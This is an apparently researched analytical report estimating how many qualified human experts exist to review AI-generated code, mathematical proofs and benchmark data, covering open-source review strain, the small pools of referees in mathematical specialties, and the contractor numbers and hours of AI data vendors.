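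The European count is best read as an upper limit. Eurostat defines ICT specialists as people who can develop, operate and maintain computer systems and whose jobs mainly involve that work, according to EU Reporter. That definition covers many network administrators and technicians who don't write software. India seems to have no comparable official count, so the gap between the two firms' figures for the country is hard to resolve.

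The firms disagree even about where the most developers live. JetBrains finds more in China than in any other country, while SlashData finds far more in North America than in Greater China. This may be partly because Chinese developers often use Chinese sites instead of GitHub and Stack Overflow.

Another reason for caution is that SlashData's estimate of the number of professional developers rose by 70% between early 2022 and early 2025, while JetBrains' estimate rose by 20% between 2022 and 2025. About 20 million is therefore the safer figure for the *credentialed pool*, which in software means people with a developer's job. Under the narrower American definition, the pool would be closer to 14 million, if the two definitions differ as much elsewhere as they do in the United States.

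### From developers to experienced reviewers

In code review, a developer reads a colleague's proposed change before it becomes part of the program. According to JetBrains data, 1,916,000 of India's 2,846,000 developers (67%) do code review as part of their work. About 703,000 (25%) have at least eleven years of professional experience.

If 25% of developers worldwide had that much experience, there would be about 5 million of them. The true number is probably higher, because only 21% of India's developers are 35 or older, compared with 40% worldwide. But the 8.4 million developers aged 35 or older include people who started programming late, so 5 to 8 million is a reasonable range. If two-thirds of them review code, there are 3.4 to 5.4 million experienced reviewers. Experienced developers probably review more often than beginners, which raises the range to roughly 4 to 6 million.

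Most of these people could judge an AI system's changes to the kind of program they work on. An engineer with fifteen years in payroll software would quickly notice that a change mishandles a mid-month pay rise, but might not notice that a change to an encryption library leaks part of a key through how long each calculation takes.

### What stands in for a licence

No credential identifies the developers who could find the second error. In the United States, a new developer typically needs a bachelor's degree but no previous experience, and in most countries anyone may write software for pay. A doctorate in computer science is better evidence of research training than of skill with code that people rely on.

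American licensing authorities introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Employers had little use for it because they could give candidates a programming task and see whether the result worked. Expertise in software is also closely tied to particular programs. Someone who knows a lot about databases in general may still need months to learn why one database stores its records in an unusual order.

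Maintainer status is the nearest equivalent to a licence in open-source projects, where anyone may read the code and propose changes. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and they usually give this power to others only after watching their work for months or years. The status applies only within that project. Companies use titles such as "principal engineer", but each sets its own standard.

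Some projects also keep records of who reviews code. Kicinski (2026), in *netdev development stats for 7.1*, scores participants in Linux networking development by roughly the number of patches they have reviewed minus the number they have posted. This score is better evidence of judgment than a count of contributions, though it doesn't measure how well people review.

AI has made contribution counts even less useful. Proposing a change to a project used to take enough effort to show that the author had learned something about it, but an AI agent can now produce one from a short prompt. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries who had experience with code review. When a newcomer submitted AI-written code, respondents gave more weight to how the person took part in the current review than to the reputation shown in their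 profile. They wanted submitters to explain the change, answer questions and take responsibility for the code afterwards.

### How few people review one component

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and on Android phones, has one of the largest groups of contributors anywhere. Version 7.0, released in April 2026, contained work from a record 2,362 developers (Corbet, *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, 2026). Two months earlier, version 6.19 had 2,141, of whom 333 were contributing for the first time (Corbet, *Development statistics for 6.19*, 2026). The number of developers rose by 10%, but the number of changes fell slightly, from 14,344 to 14,251.

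Far fewer people know large parts of the code. In *Assessing Code Authorship* (2017), Avelino, Passos and colleagues found that 26% of kernel developers had made significant contributions. Of these main authors, 3% were responsible for hundreds of files each and 75% for at most 11. If the same shares held for version 7.0, about 610 of its developers would be main authors, and about 18 of those would be responsible for hundreds of files. The shares describe code built up over many years, so applying them to one version gives only an order of magnitude.

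Reviewing is also very concentrated. Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, analysed more than 80,000 reviews in five large projects, including Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers, and the compilers for the programming languages Rust and C#. The top 20% of reviewers did 75% to 84% of the reviewing, depending on the project.

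If a similar fifth of the world's 4 to 6 million experienced reviewers could judge the hardest code in their area, there would be about a million *research-level specialists* in software. This inference is weak because five prominent projects may not resemble the private code that most developers work on, and some people review a lot because they are available rather than because they are the best judges.

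Hajari and colleagues counted the developers who had changed or reviewed each file and were still active in the project. On average, 33% of files had at most one such developer, and in the Rust project 45% did. Small projects can also depend heavily on one or two people. *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (2024) cites an earlier finding that 65% of a sample of open-source projects relied on two or fewer contributors.

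The official list of reviewers is short even for a large and critical component. In 2025 the Linux kernel's list of maintainers named four maintainers and one designated reviewer for its general networking code. Others also reviewed networking patches, especially within their own specialties, but every patch author was supposed to consult these five.

The encryption library OpenSSL shows what can happen when very few people check critical code. In 2011 a contributor forgot to verify the length of a message, and the core developer who reviewed the change missed the error too. The error became the Heartbleed bug, which let attackers read passwords and keys from web servers' memory until it was discovered in 2014. Much of the web depended on OpenSSL, which had one full-time developer at the time.

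Projects can't easily reduce the concentration of review work by giving reviews to other people. When Hajari and colleagues simulated a rule that assigned reviews to whoever would learn most from them, reviewers' familiarity with the files fell by 41%. A rule that accounted for expertise and workload reduced the concentration of work by 12% and slightly raised familiarity. Projects can spread some of the work, but most of it stays with the same experts.

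### Reviewers and the flood of AI-written code

Reviewers were already scarce before AI agents began submitting code in large numbers. *Learning From Developers* (2026) found that 53.2% of patches proposed to the kernel's memory management code in 2024 had received no review. The study attributes this to a lack of experts, although some of the unreviewed patches may not have deserved a review. Slow replies and paperwork were not the main causes, since 70% of replies came within five hours and administration was a small part of the work.

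AI has since made submissions much easier to produce. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes the effect on Apache DataFusion, software that developers use to build databases. Open pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting a decision, rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. The number of people submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened twelve in under three hours. The project now allows most outside contributors only three open requests at a time.

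Lamb's examples show why this work needs people who know the system. AI-written code often works but solves a problem nobody has, or hides a symptom without fixing its cause. Automated tests miss such faults when the code does what its author asked for. In one case, Lamb's questions led the author to cut more than 1,200 changed lines to 191. In another, several contributors had each added a special case for one kind of database query, and every patch introduced new wrong answers. The maintainers stopped accepting the patches and began a redesign.

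In a Linux Foundation survey reported in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), 234 open-source contributors and maintainers estimated that about a quarter of incoming changes to their projects were low-quality or AI-generated. The estimate was close to a third for projects with more than 50 contributors. This category also includes good AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues point out that when AI-written code arrives without an explanation, proper testing or anyone to take responsibility for it, reviewers have to make up for what is missing. They also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

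Companies face the same pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) mentions a mid-sized firm where managers ordered developers to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review grew just as much, and AI review largely replaced human review.

Using AI to review code doesn't necessarily reduce the work for people. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer after its release in February 2025. Maintainers at first received sharply more submissions and had more reviewing to do. Over time people submitted less, but the increase in submissions from automated accounts lasted. Reviews of people's submissions became quicker, while reviews of automated submissions took longer.

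Records of completed reviews may also overstate how much people check. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. Lamb has seen maintainers approve changes apparently because an agent had approved them. Counting everyone who clicks "approve" would therefore include some people who used little judgment.

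The strain can also reduce the number of reviewers, even in components that have few experts. One reviewer of the kernel's memory management code stepped down because AI-generated patches were wasting too much time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, saw signs in November that the surge of AI-prompted patches to the kernel had peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). At DataFusion, the number of open pull requests was still climbing in December.

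Better AI output may not free much of the experts' time. The project behind the data-transfer tool curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in January 2026, after a surge of worthless AI-generated ones. By April its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that such reports had stopped and that the project was receiving more and more very good ones, nearly all written with the help of AI. Maintainers can close a worthless report once they recognise it, but when a report is good, somebody has to understand the flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else.

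## How specialization divides a field into small groups of judges

Number theory has perhaps 4,400 active researchers worldwide, and about 50 people may be able to referee a new proof in one of its branches. The first figure is extrapolated from seven people in a random sample. The second also depends on a guess about how many researchers can judge new work, so it could be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

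### Specialties in the doctorate records

American doctorate records from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics show how small some specialties are. The third column below gives the estimated number of researchers, calculated as for biology and chemistry from the doctorates awarded in 2024.

| Specialty | US doctorates, 2024 | Implied US researchers | Doctorates in a related general category |
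|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra and number theory | 79 | 940 | 728 (mathematics) |
| Virology | 91 | 1,300 | 258 (microbiology) |
| Human and medical genetics | 66 | 930 | 133 (genetics) |
| Theoretical and computational chemistry | 207 | 2,800 | 645 (chemistry) |

These estimates assume that every specialty has grown by 3% a year, which is unlikely. They also leave out the specialists in the last column. Of the 921 doctorates in the mathematics category, 728 were in "mathematics, general", 79 in algebra and number theory, and 114 in all other categories. If the general group divides in the same proportions as the rest, it contains another 298 algebraists and number theorists, for a total of 377. That is probably too high, because geometers and topologists have no category of their own and may be more likely to choose the general one. The true number could be between 79 and about 380.

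Even a correct count would cover too broad a group. A virologist who studies how herpesviruses stay dormant in nerve cells may be a poor judge of a claim about how influenza copies its genes.

Mathematics has a much finer classification, maintained by the two main indexes of its literature, Mathematical Reviews and zbMATH. Their *Mathematics Subject Classification 2020* has 63 broad areas, 529 narrower classes and 6,022 of the narrowest kind. Optimizing the flow of a fluid falls into three of the narrowest classes, depending on whether the fluid is compressible and whether it is viscous. With 250,000 active researchers in the mathematical sciences, there are about 42 for each of the narrowest classes. If each researcher works in five of them, the average class has about 200 people. Some classes are only for textbooks, history or software, so the real specialties are somewhat larger than that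 average.

The classification also lags behind new specialties, because its editors revise it only every ten years. The 2020 revision added 486 classes at the narrowest level and retired 113.

### From seven authors to fifty judges

Number theory was the main area of 7 of the 401 authors (1.75%) in Agustín-Aquino's random sample of MathSciNet. The sampled part of the index has about 617,000 authors, so roughly 10,800 of them have published mainly in number theory. Because this estimate is based on only seven people, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5,000 to 22,000.

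Most of those authors entered the index by about 2012. The calculation below applies the 1.75% to all 1.3 million authors, then removes those with fewer than three papers or none in the past five years. It divides the rest among about twenty branches, the number the classification lists for number theory. The last step assumes that one in four active researchers can judge new work in their branch, the same made-up share used for the invented field with 100,000 degree holders.

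| Step | Central figure | Range from sampling error alone |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who have published mainly in number theory | 22,700 | 11,000–46,000 |
| Active researchers with at least three papers | 4,400 | 2,100–8,900 |
| Active researchers in an average branch | 220 | 110–450 |
| People able to judge new work in that branch | 55 | 26–110 |

The doctorate figures give an estimate of the same order of magnitude. If the 940 American researchers in algebra and number theory are 10% to 20% of the world's total, the two subjects together have 4,700 to 9,400 researchers worldwide, not counting anyone in the general category.

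The assumed share of one in four affects the estimate as much as the sampling error does. MathSciNet and zbMATH reviewers make up 11% to 14% of active researchers across the mathematical sciences, and using that share instead would reduce the estimate from 55 to between 24 and 31. Branches also differ in size, so some have far fewer judges than the average.

Group theory may be smaller still. At most four authors in the sample worked in it, which implies no more than 2,500 active researchers, though an estimate based on so few authors is even less reliable. These researchers have to judge the many group theory papers in the October release, including a proof of the Boone–Higman conjecture, about which groups have a solvable word problem. Henry Wilton told Proofs and Prompts that the quality of the write-ups varied wildly, so some papers will probably take much longer to check than their length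 suggests.

### Two proofs that few people could check

The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005. Hales had meanwhile started a project to verify the whole proof by computer, and it finished in 2014.

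The panel was large for mathematics, where a paper usually has one or two referees. The work was hard mostly because there was so much material, and more people with the same skills might have finished it sooner.

Adding referees would have helped less with Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *a* + *b* = *c*. In August 2012 Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted four papers that run to more than 500 pages and use a theory he had developed largely alone. In a progress report at the end of 2014, he could name three mathematicians who had studied the theory thoroughly.

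In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, specialists in neighboring parts of number theory, spent a week in Kyoto discussing Mochizuki's proof with him. They concluded that one crucial step had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. His own institute's journal accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Many number theorists remained unconvinced.

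After years of study, a few people had the background to judge the proof, but most of them had learned the theory from its author. Outside critics were more independent but had spent less time on the material. In a field with hundreds of qualified people, others could have settled the disagreement.

### Who checked the AI results of 2026

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Live in the Future (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians, including Tim Gowers, Noga Alon and Will Sawin, verified and refined the result in a companion paper.

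The problem belongs to discrete geometry, but the model solved it with algebraic number theory, which few geometers know well. A geometer could judge whether the result was important but had to rely on a number theorist for much of the proof. Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of Erdős's problems, told The Decoder that he expected many algebraic number theorists to look at other open problems in discrete geometry. If they do, more people will be able to judge such results. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that people had improved substantially on the model's result within weeks.

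The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the October result on the zeros of the zeta function, relied partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered. Both worked through it with other number theorists. Thirteen days after the release, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts understood the proof, which was not the case for other recent AI proofs. Dunn described it as a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. Specialists probably found it easier to follow because they recognized the ideas, even though nobody had combined them before.

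Two weeks after OpenAI released its 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, mathematicians believed that the proof was correct but had learned very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, said that the proof was "not written for humans".

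Fame attracted expert readers to all three results. A result that interests only thirty people has to compete for their attention, and most of the 372 problems in the October release are closer to that case. Proof checkers can certify a result that nobody has read. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes one example, November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. But Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said of that theorem, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

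### How much neighboring specialists can do

The pool may be larger than 55, because people can often judge work outside their own branch. Most proofs consist largely of routine steps that any good mathematician in a nearby subject can follow. Some results are also easier to check than to find. Leech and colleagues counted 78 problems that ended in a counterexample, out of 372 in the October release. An outsider can sometimes verify an explicit counterexample by direct calculation, though not in the case of the unit distance result.

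Mathematicians also publish in more areas than they used to. In Agustín-Aquino's sample, among authors with more than one paper, the share who had published in four or more areas rose from 16% in 2005 to 30%. The pools of qualified judges may not have grown to match, because someone can add an area by joining a paper whose difficult part a coauthor wrote.

Several judges can also divide a paper between them. A problem in First Proof's second batch, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, took its three contributors four to five weeks to solve. They said that some of them had the main idea while others knew how to prove the estimates it needed. Two referees with the same split of skills could presumably check the proof without either understanding all of it.

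Dividing a paper between two referees risks missing an error in how the parts fit together. One referee may confirm that an estimate holds for smooth functions while the other assumes that it holds for all continuous ones. Somebody has to compare exactly what the first part proves with what the second part uses. Dividing the paper also requires a judge from each of two small pools, although that is usually easier than finding one person who belongs to both. If 5% of the 55 judges in one branch also know a second branch well enough, only about three people could judge the whole paper alone.

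### What is lost with distance

AI-written proofs seem particularly hard for non-specialists to judge. For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 expert referees graded 39 AI solutions to ten research problems. The solutions tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Some justified a key claim with the phrase "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result. A mathematician from a neighboring subfield can confirm the routine steps but may not know whether the arguments really are standard.

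Plagiarism is also easy for people outside a specialty to miss. Richard Schwartz set a problem about triangulated strips, and several solutions borrowed phrasing, terminology and even labels from an earlier paper of his without citing it. Someone who had never read that paper could have mistaken the borrowed approach for an original idea.

Knowing the right earlier work can save a great deal of time. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew the relevant earlier paper to solve the problem fairly quickly, and thought that someone who didn't know it might need years. Another pair of contributors took several days to find their example, and a referee said that an expert who knew two particular lines of work could have found it in a few hours. These are opinions about solving problems, but a judge who lacks the same background probably loses time for the same reason.

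Better measurements come from research funding. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 142 researchers at a medical school each scored 15 grant proposals. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. They may have noticed more flaws in those proposals or been harder on rivals, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

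In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) partly separated expertise from bias by comparing reviewers' decisions at the US National Institutes of Health with the research that applicants went on to publish. Reviewers were better at telling strong proposals from weak ones in their own area, but they were also biased in favor of that area. The gain in information slightly outweighed the bias. The study did not test whether reviewers could find an error in a finished proof, where distance from the reviewer's specialty may matter more because a single error can invalidate the whole argument.

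### Conflicts of interest and panels of three

Li's result is a problem for small pools of judges, because the people who know a topic best are also the most likely to have a stake in it. Journals usually avoid referees who have recently worked with an author. An AI-written paper may have no human author, but it can still prove a conjecture that a referee has spent years on, or make the referee's unfinished paper pointless. Radziwiłł and Dunn were obvious choices to read a proof that used their techniques, but they also had something to gain from its success.

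Work for AI companies is a newer source of conflicts of interest. First Proof required the mathematicians who contributed problems not to work or consult for such companies from March to September 2026. It also gave the AI systems animal names to hide which one had produced each solution. Its budget included unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it gave each referee modest research funding. The people who know most about testing AI on mathematics often also build the systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the subject, discloses that nine of its authors developed or led one of the four systems in that batch of First Proof.

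Reliable judgment also takes more than one person. First Proof assigned two or three referees to each solution and let them ask one another only for mathematical clarification, so that each reached a separate verdict. It took several rounds of invitations to confirm three referees for each problem, even though the solutions were at most 12 pages long and the project was prominent, with its own grading meeting at Harvard. The problems' contributors suggested the referees, and having chosen problems they knew how to solve helped them identify the right experts. With a proof from an AI company, someone first has to work out which specialists are needed to judge it.

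If one in five of the 55 judges in the average branch of number theory has a conflict of interest, 44 remain. That is enough for 14 panels of three, provided nobody declines. Shared training would make the panels less independent than they look, especially in a branch that small. Inviting one judge from a neighboring branch would reduce that risk, but that judge would be more likely than a specialist to miss an error.

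Reviewing wrong answers takes up the time of the same few experts. In First Proof's third batch, which again needed thirty experts, an incorrect solution could score below zero, while a blank one scored zero. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a system called Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems. With two or three referees per submission, that saved 10 to 15 expert reviews.

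## How many experts AI companies and data vendors have recruited

Data vendors advertise networks of half a million to five million experts, but only a small fraction of these people do paid work in a given week. Mercor, the vendor with the most usable figures, had about 30,000 contractors working roughly 42,000 hours a day in mid-2026, the equivalent of 7,400 full-time jobs. Their work spans occupations as different as law and soccer commentary, so research-level specialists account for only part of those hours. The expert panels behind well-known AI benchmarks are far smaller, with about thirty to a thousand people each.

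### What the advertised networks count

Mercor hires professionals to write tasks for AI models and grade the results, mostly for the leading AI developers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced that the company had raised $750 million and described "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models. They can't all be getting paid today, because Mercor says it pays experts a total of $4 million a day, which would be 80 cents each.

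Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The five million are therefore registered experts, of whom about 0.6% are active contractors.

Handshake's figure of 500,000 PhDs counts people who had joined a job site, and most of them may never have considered AI work. Handshake is a career site for American students and graduates that began connecting its users with AI developers in 2025. The Letter Two's *The New Side Hustle for Graduate Students* (2025) reports that the site had more than 18 million users, of whom three million held graduate degrees and more than 500,000 had PhDs. The company has also changed how it describes its users. An undated job advertisement, Handshake's *AI Research Scientist*, describes a network of 18 million students, while a later one with the same title, Handshake's *AI Research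 Scientist* (2026), describes 20 million "knowledge workers".

The figure of 500,000 PhDs on Handshake's list is plausible, though it equals nearly nine years of American doctorates in all subjects. If these PhDs are spread across fields as the doctorates of 2024 were, about 18,000 are in mathematics and statistics, 84,000 in biology and 24,000 in chemistry. The list would then include a substantial share of the people in the United States with doctorates in these fields, but these numbers don't measure how many would agree to check AI work.

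Scale AI, one of the older vendors, has more than 700,000 "M.A.'s, Ph.D.'s, and college graduates", according to an extract from The Verge and New York Magazine in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. The figure doesn't separate new college graduates from professors, so it doesn't help much with estimating the number of specialists.

Published counts of Surge AI's contractors differ by a factor of twenty. Its founder, Edwin Chen, counts more than one million, according to Nguyen (2025) in *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire*. The investment research firm Sacra gives about 50,000 expert contractors in *Surge AI*. Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024. If it had paid all of that to contractors, a million people would have received an average of $1,200 each for the year, and 50,000 would have received an average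 of $24,000. Chen's count probably includes many people who worked briefly or only signed up, while Sacra's looks closer to the number actively working.

Turing, which began by matching programmers with employers, announced in March 2025 that it had more than four million software engineers, data scientists and other technical experts. If most of them are software developers, either Turing has registered about a fifth of the world's 20 million professional developers, or its list includes many amateurs and students. In 2026 the company launched a separate network, Turing Frontier, for "the most accomplished experts in their fields", which suggests that most of the four million are not at that level.

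All these companies have a commercial reason to report the largest number of experts they can defend. AI developers want a vendor that can find an unusual specialist quickly, and investors want a network that rivals can't easily copy. The numbers can't be added together, because an expert can easily join two or three networks and be counted in each.

### From payouts to hours

Money is a better guide to working time than membership, because vendors mostly pay by the hour. Mercor's website includes an undated headline that puts average pay at more than $95 an hour. Dividing the daily payout by this rate gives

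$4,000,000 / $95 ≈ 42,100 hours a day

or about 295,000 hours a week. Shared among 30,000 contractors, that is

295,000 / 30,000 ≈ 9.8 hours a week each

and at 40 hours a week it equals about 7,400 full-time jobs.

Ten hours a week fits what the vendors and their partners report. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that some Mercor contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. Handshake tells applicants to expect 5 to 20 hours, and Howard University's *Graduate Employer of the Month* says Handshake's projects usually take 6 to 10.

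Mercor's payout of $4 million a day is plausible given its revenue. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June. The payout comes to $1.46 billion a year, or 73% of that revenue, which would leave 27% for Mercor's own costs and profit. Both figures come from the company, so this shows only that they are consistent with each other.

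Mercor's reported headcount is less convincing than its reported payout. According to Data Phoenix, Mercor paid over 30,000 contractors a total of more than $1.5 million a day in October 2025, at an average of $85 an hour. Angelo gives $2 million a day and $86 an hour for January 2026. The last row below assumes 30,000 contractors throughout.

| | October 2025 | January 2026 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
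| Paid out per day | $1.5 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Average hourly pay | $85 | $86 | $95 |
| Hours per day | 17,600 | 23,300 | 42,100 |
| Full-time equivalents | 3,100 | 4,100 | 7,400 |
| Hours per contractor per week | 4.1 | 5.4 | 9.8 |

The payout rose by a factor of 2.7 in less than a year, while the number of contractors supposedly stayed at 30,000. Perhaps contractors more than doubled their hours. It seems at least as likely that 30,000 is an old number that the company and journalists kept repeating. If each contractor still worked 4.1 hours a week, there would have been about 72,000 of them in mid-2026, or 1.4% of the network.

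Accounts also differ on what the number measures. Angelo's article gives it as the number of people Mercor hired during 2025, while beSpacific's extract gives it as the number who work on the platform each week. These figures would normally be different. If Mercor hired 30,000 people in a year and each stayed three months, only 7,500 would be working at any one time, and January's payout would imply that each worked about 22 hours a week.

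None of this affects the estimate of 42,100 hours a day, which depends only on the payout and the pay rate. The pay rate is undated, however, and using January's $86 with the mid-2026 payout would raise the estimate to 46,500 hours. A larger error could come from how Mercor computes the average. Suppose one contractor works 5 hours at $150 and another works 20 hours at $40. Their rates average $95, but they earn $1,550 for 25 hours, or $62 an hour. Dividing $1,550 by $95 would give about 16 hours instead of 25. If Mercor averages over people and low-paid contractors work longer hours, the true total is higher than 42,100.

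The estimate could instead be too high. If "daily" means only weekdays, Mercor's $4 million a day covers about 211,000 hours a week, or 5,300 full-time jobs. Some of those hours also go to learning a project's rules, since vendors often pay for training.

The same method gives a rougher figure for Handshake. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts its annualized revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January. Howard University gives pay of $65 to $80 an hour. If Handshake also passes on 73% of its revenue, and pays $72.50 on average, it buys

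$1 billion × 0.73 / $72.50 ≈ 10 million hours a year

which is about 4,800 full-time jobs, or 24,000 people working eight hours a week. If it passes on only half its revenue, the result falls to 3,300 full-time jobs.

A typical Handshake contractor, or "fellow", may work much less in total than eight hours a week for a year. An undated copy of a Handshake recruitment page, on an unrelated website, lists more than 100,000 fellows and $100 million in payouts. If the copy is genuine, fellows had earned an average of about $1,000 each, or about 14 hours' pay at $72.50 an hour. Many had probably done one short project or none.

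By these estimates, Mercor and Handshake together pay for the equivalent of roughly 12,000 full-time workers. Mercor's contractors work more hours in a day than the estimated 29,000 needed to review OpenAI's October mathematics papers, but very few of them could referee one of those papers.

### Whom the vendors hire

Much of the paid work needs no research training. Angelo describes a Mercor contractor with a background in news and social media marketing who transcribes what happens in videos and rates the quality of AI-generated ones. Mercor has advertised for linguists and soccer commentators. Its advertised rates range from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Other vendors have advertised for chefs, police sergeants and rental-counter clerks, according to beSpacific, and one wanted experts in the humor of North American teenagers.

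These people may be experts in their own work, and a developer training a model to write recipes needs a chef. No vendor publishes its active contractors by field and level of training, so the share of hours that comes from research-level specialists in the six fields is a guess. If it were 10%, Mercor would be buying about 4,200 such hours a day, equivalent to 740 full-time jobs. At 2%, it would be buying the equivalent of about 150 full-time jobs.

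Vendors vet people quickly because they hire so many of them. Mercor applicants take an interview with an AI system that adapts its questions to their field, and Mercor's staff review the result. Turing also uses AI to vet people, and its chief executive credits this with helping the platform grow quickly.

Handshake requires graduate-level expertise for most roles, but sometimes accepts people without a degree who can show that they know the subject. New fellows complete about two hours of lessons and a quiz, then a practice task on which reviewers give feedback. The practice task is the most informative step because it shows the person working, but it probably tests whether they can follow a project's grading rules more than whether they could judge new research.

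Handshake also forbids fellows from using outside AI tools such as ChatGPT for their answers. A fellow who breaks this rule can look productive while contributing little judgment, and the payout records would still include those hours.

### The panels behind AI benchmarks

Benchmark builders usually need fewer experts than vendors do, and they often publish more about them. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle conversations about health, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *Medmarks* (2026). That is about 19 conversations and 185 criteria per physician. Assuming each conversation took an hour, the job took 5,000 hours, which is about how much Mercor's contractors now work, combined, every three hours.

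The panel is spread thinly across countries and specialties. Sixty countries and 26 specialties make 1,560 combinations, so 262 physicians, counted once each, could cover at most 17% of them. A criterion about treating kidney disease in a poor country may come from a kidney specialist who has never worked in one. Agreement among physicians is an additional check on part of the test, because several of them validated each of 34 criteria for critical behavior, such as when to refer a patient to emergency care.

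Once a panel of physicians has written grading criteria, a language model can apply them to any number of new answers without taking more of the physicians' time. This works when experts can write down in advance what a good answer must contain. They usually can't do this for a new proof, because the flaw may be in a step that nobody expected.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, also avoids repeated grading, by using problems with definite answers that a program can check. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original problems, and other mathematicians reviewed them. The panel was chosen for its ability to write hard problems, which overlaps with the ability to judge research but isn't the same.

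Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, had nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. The organizers vetted questions more than contributors. Anyone could submit a question, and software discarded those that leading models could already answer. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 reached human reviewers, who needed a graduate degree. A $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

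That process let errors through. In 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse found that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published evidence. FutureHouse noted that reviewers did not have to verify a question's full justification if this would take more than five minutes. At five minutes each, reviewing 13,000 questions once takes less than 1,100 hours. The exam's organizers had recruited plenty of people with the right degrees but hadn't asked them to spend enough time reviewing.

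GDPval, OpenAI's test of ordinary professional work, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers. Its experts needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. OpenAI interviewed them by video, checked their backgrounds, trained them and gave them a quiz. The full set has 1,320 tasks that take a professional about seven hours each, or more than 9,000 hours in total. The panel is well suited to judging contracts or care plans, but OpenAI didn't recruit it to judge research.

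First Proof's much smaller panel of 30 referees is the closest match to research-level judging. The people who contributed the problems suggested the referees. Personal recommendation is probably the best vetting available for frontier work, but it is hard to scale because someone has to know each specialty well enough to recommend its judges. In a 2026 job advertisement, Handshake proposes to build public benchmarks with "thousands of the world's top experts", and selecting that many would need a different method.

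### Willing at a known price

A vendor's payouts, unlike a licensing register, cover only people who agreed to do the work for the pay offered. Between October 2025 and mid-2026, Mercor's average pay rose by about 12% while the hours it bought rose by about 140%. The supply of willing professionals was therefore far from exhausted, at least across all occupations combined. This may not hold for a branch of number theory with 55 qualified judges, where higher pay can only buy more hours from the same 55 people.

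Most of Mercor's registered experts may be waiting for an offer, so 0.6% should not be treated as their participation rate. Handshake warns applicants that they aren't guaranteed a project and that invitations depend on its clients' current needs. Some projects also limit the hours a fellow may work each week, according to Handshake's *Introduction to the MOVE Program*. Some people may therefore work only ten hours a week because the vendors don't want more from them, though they would happily do more.

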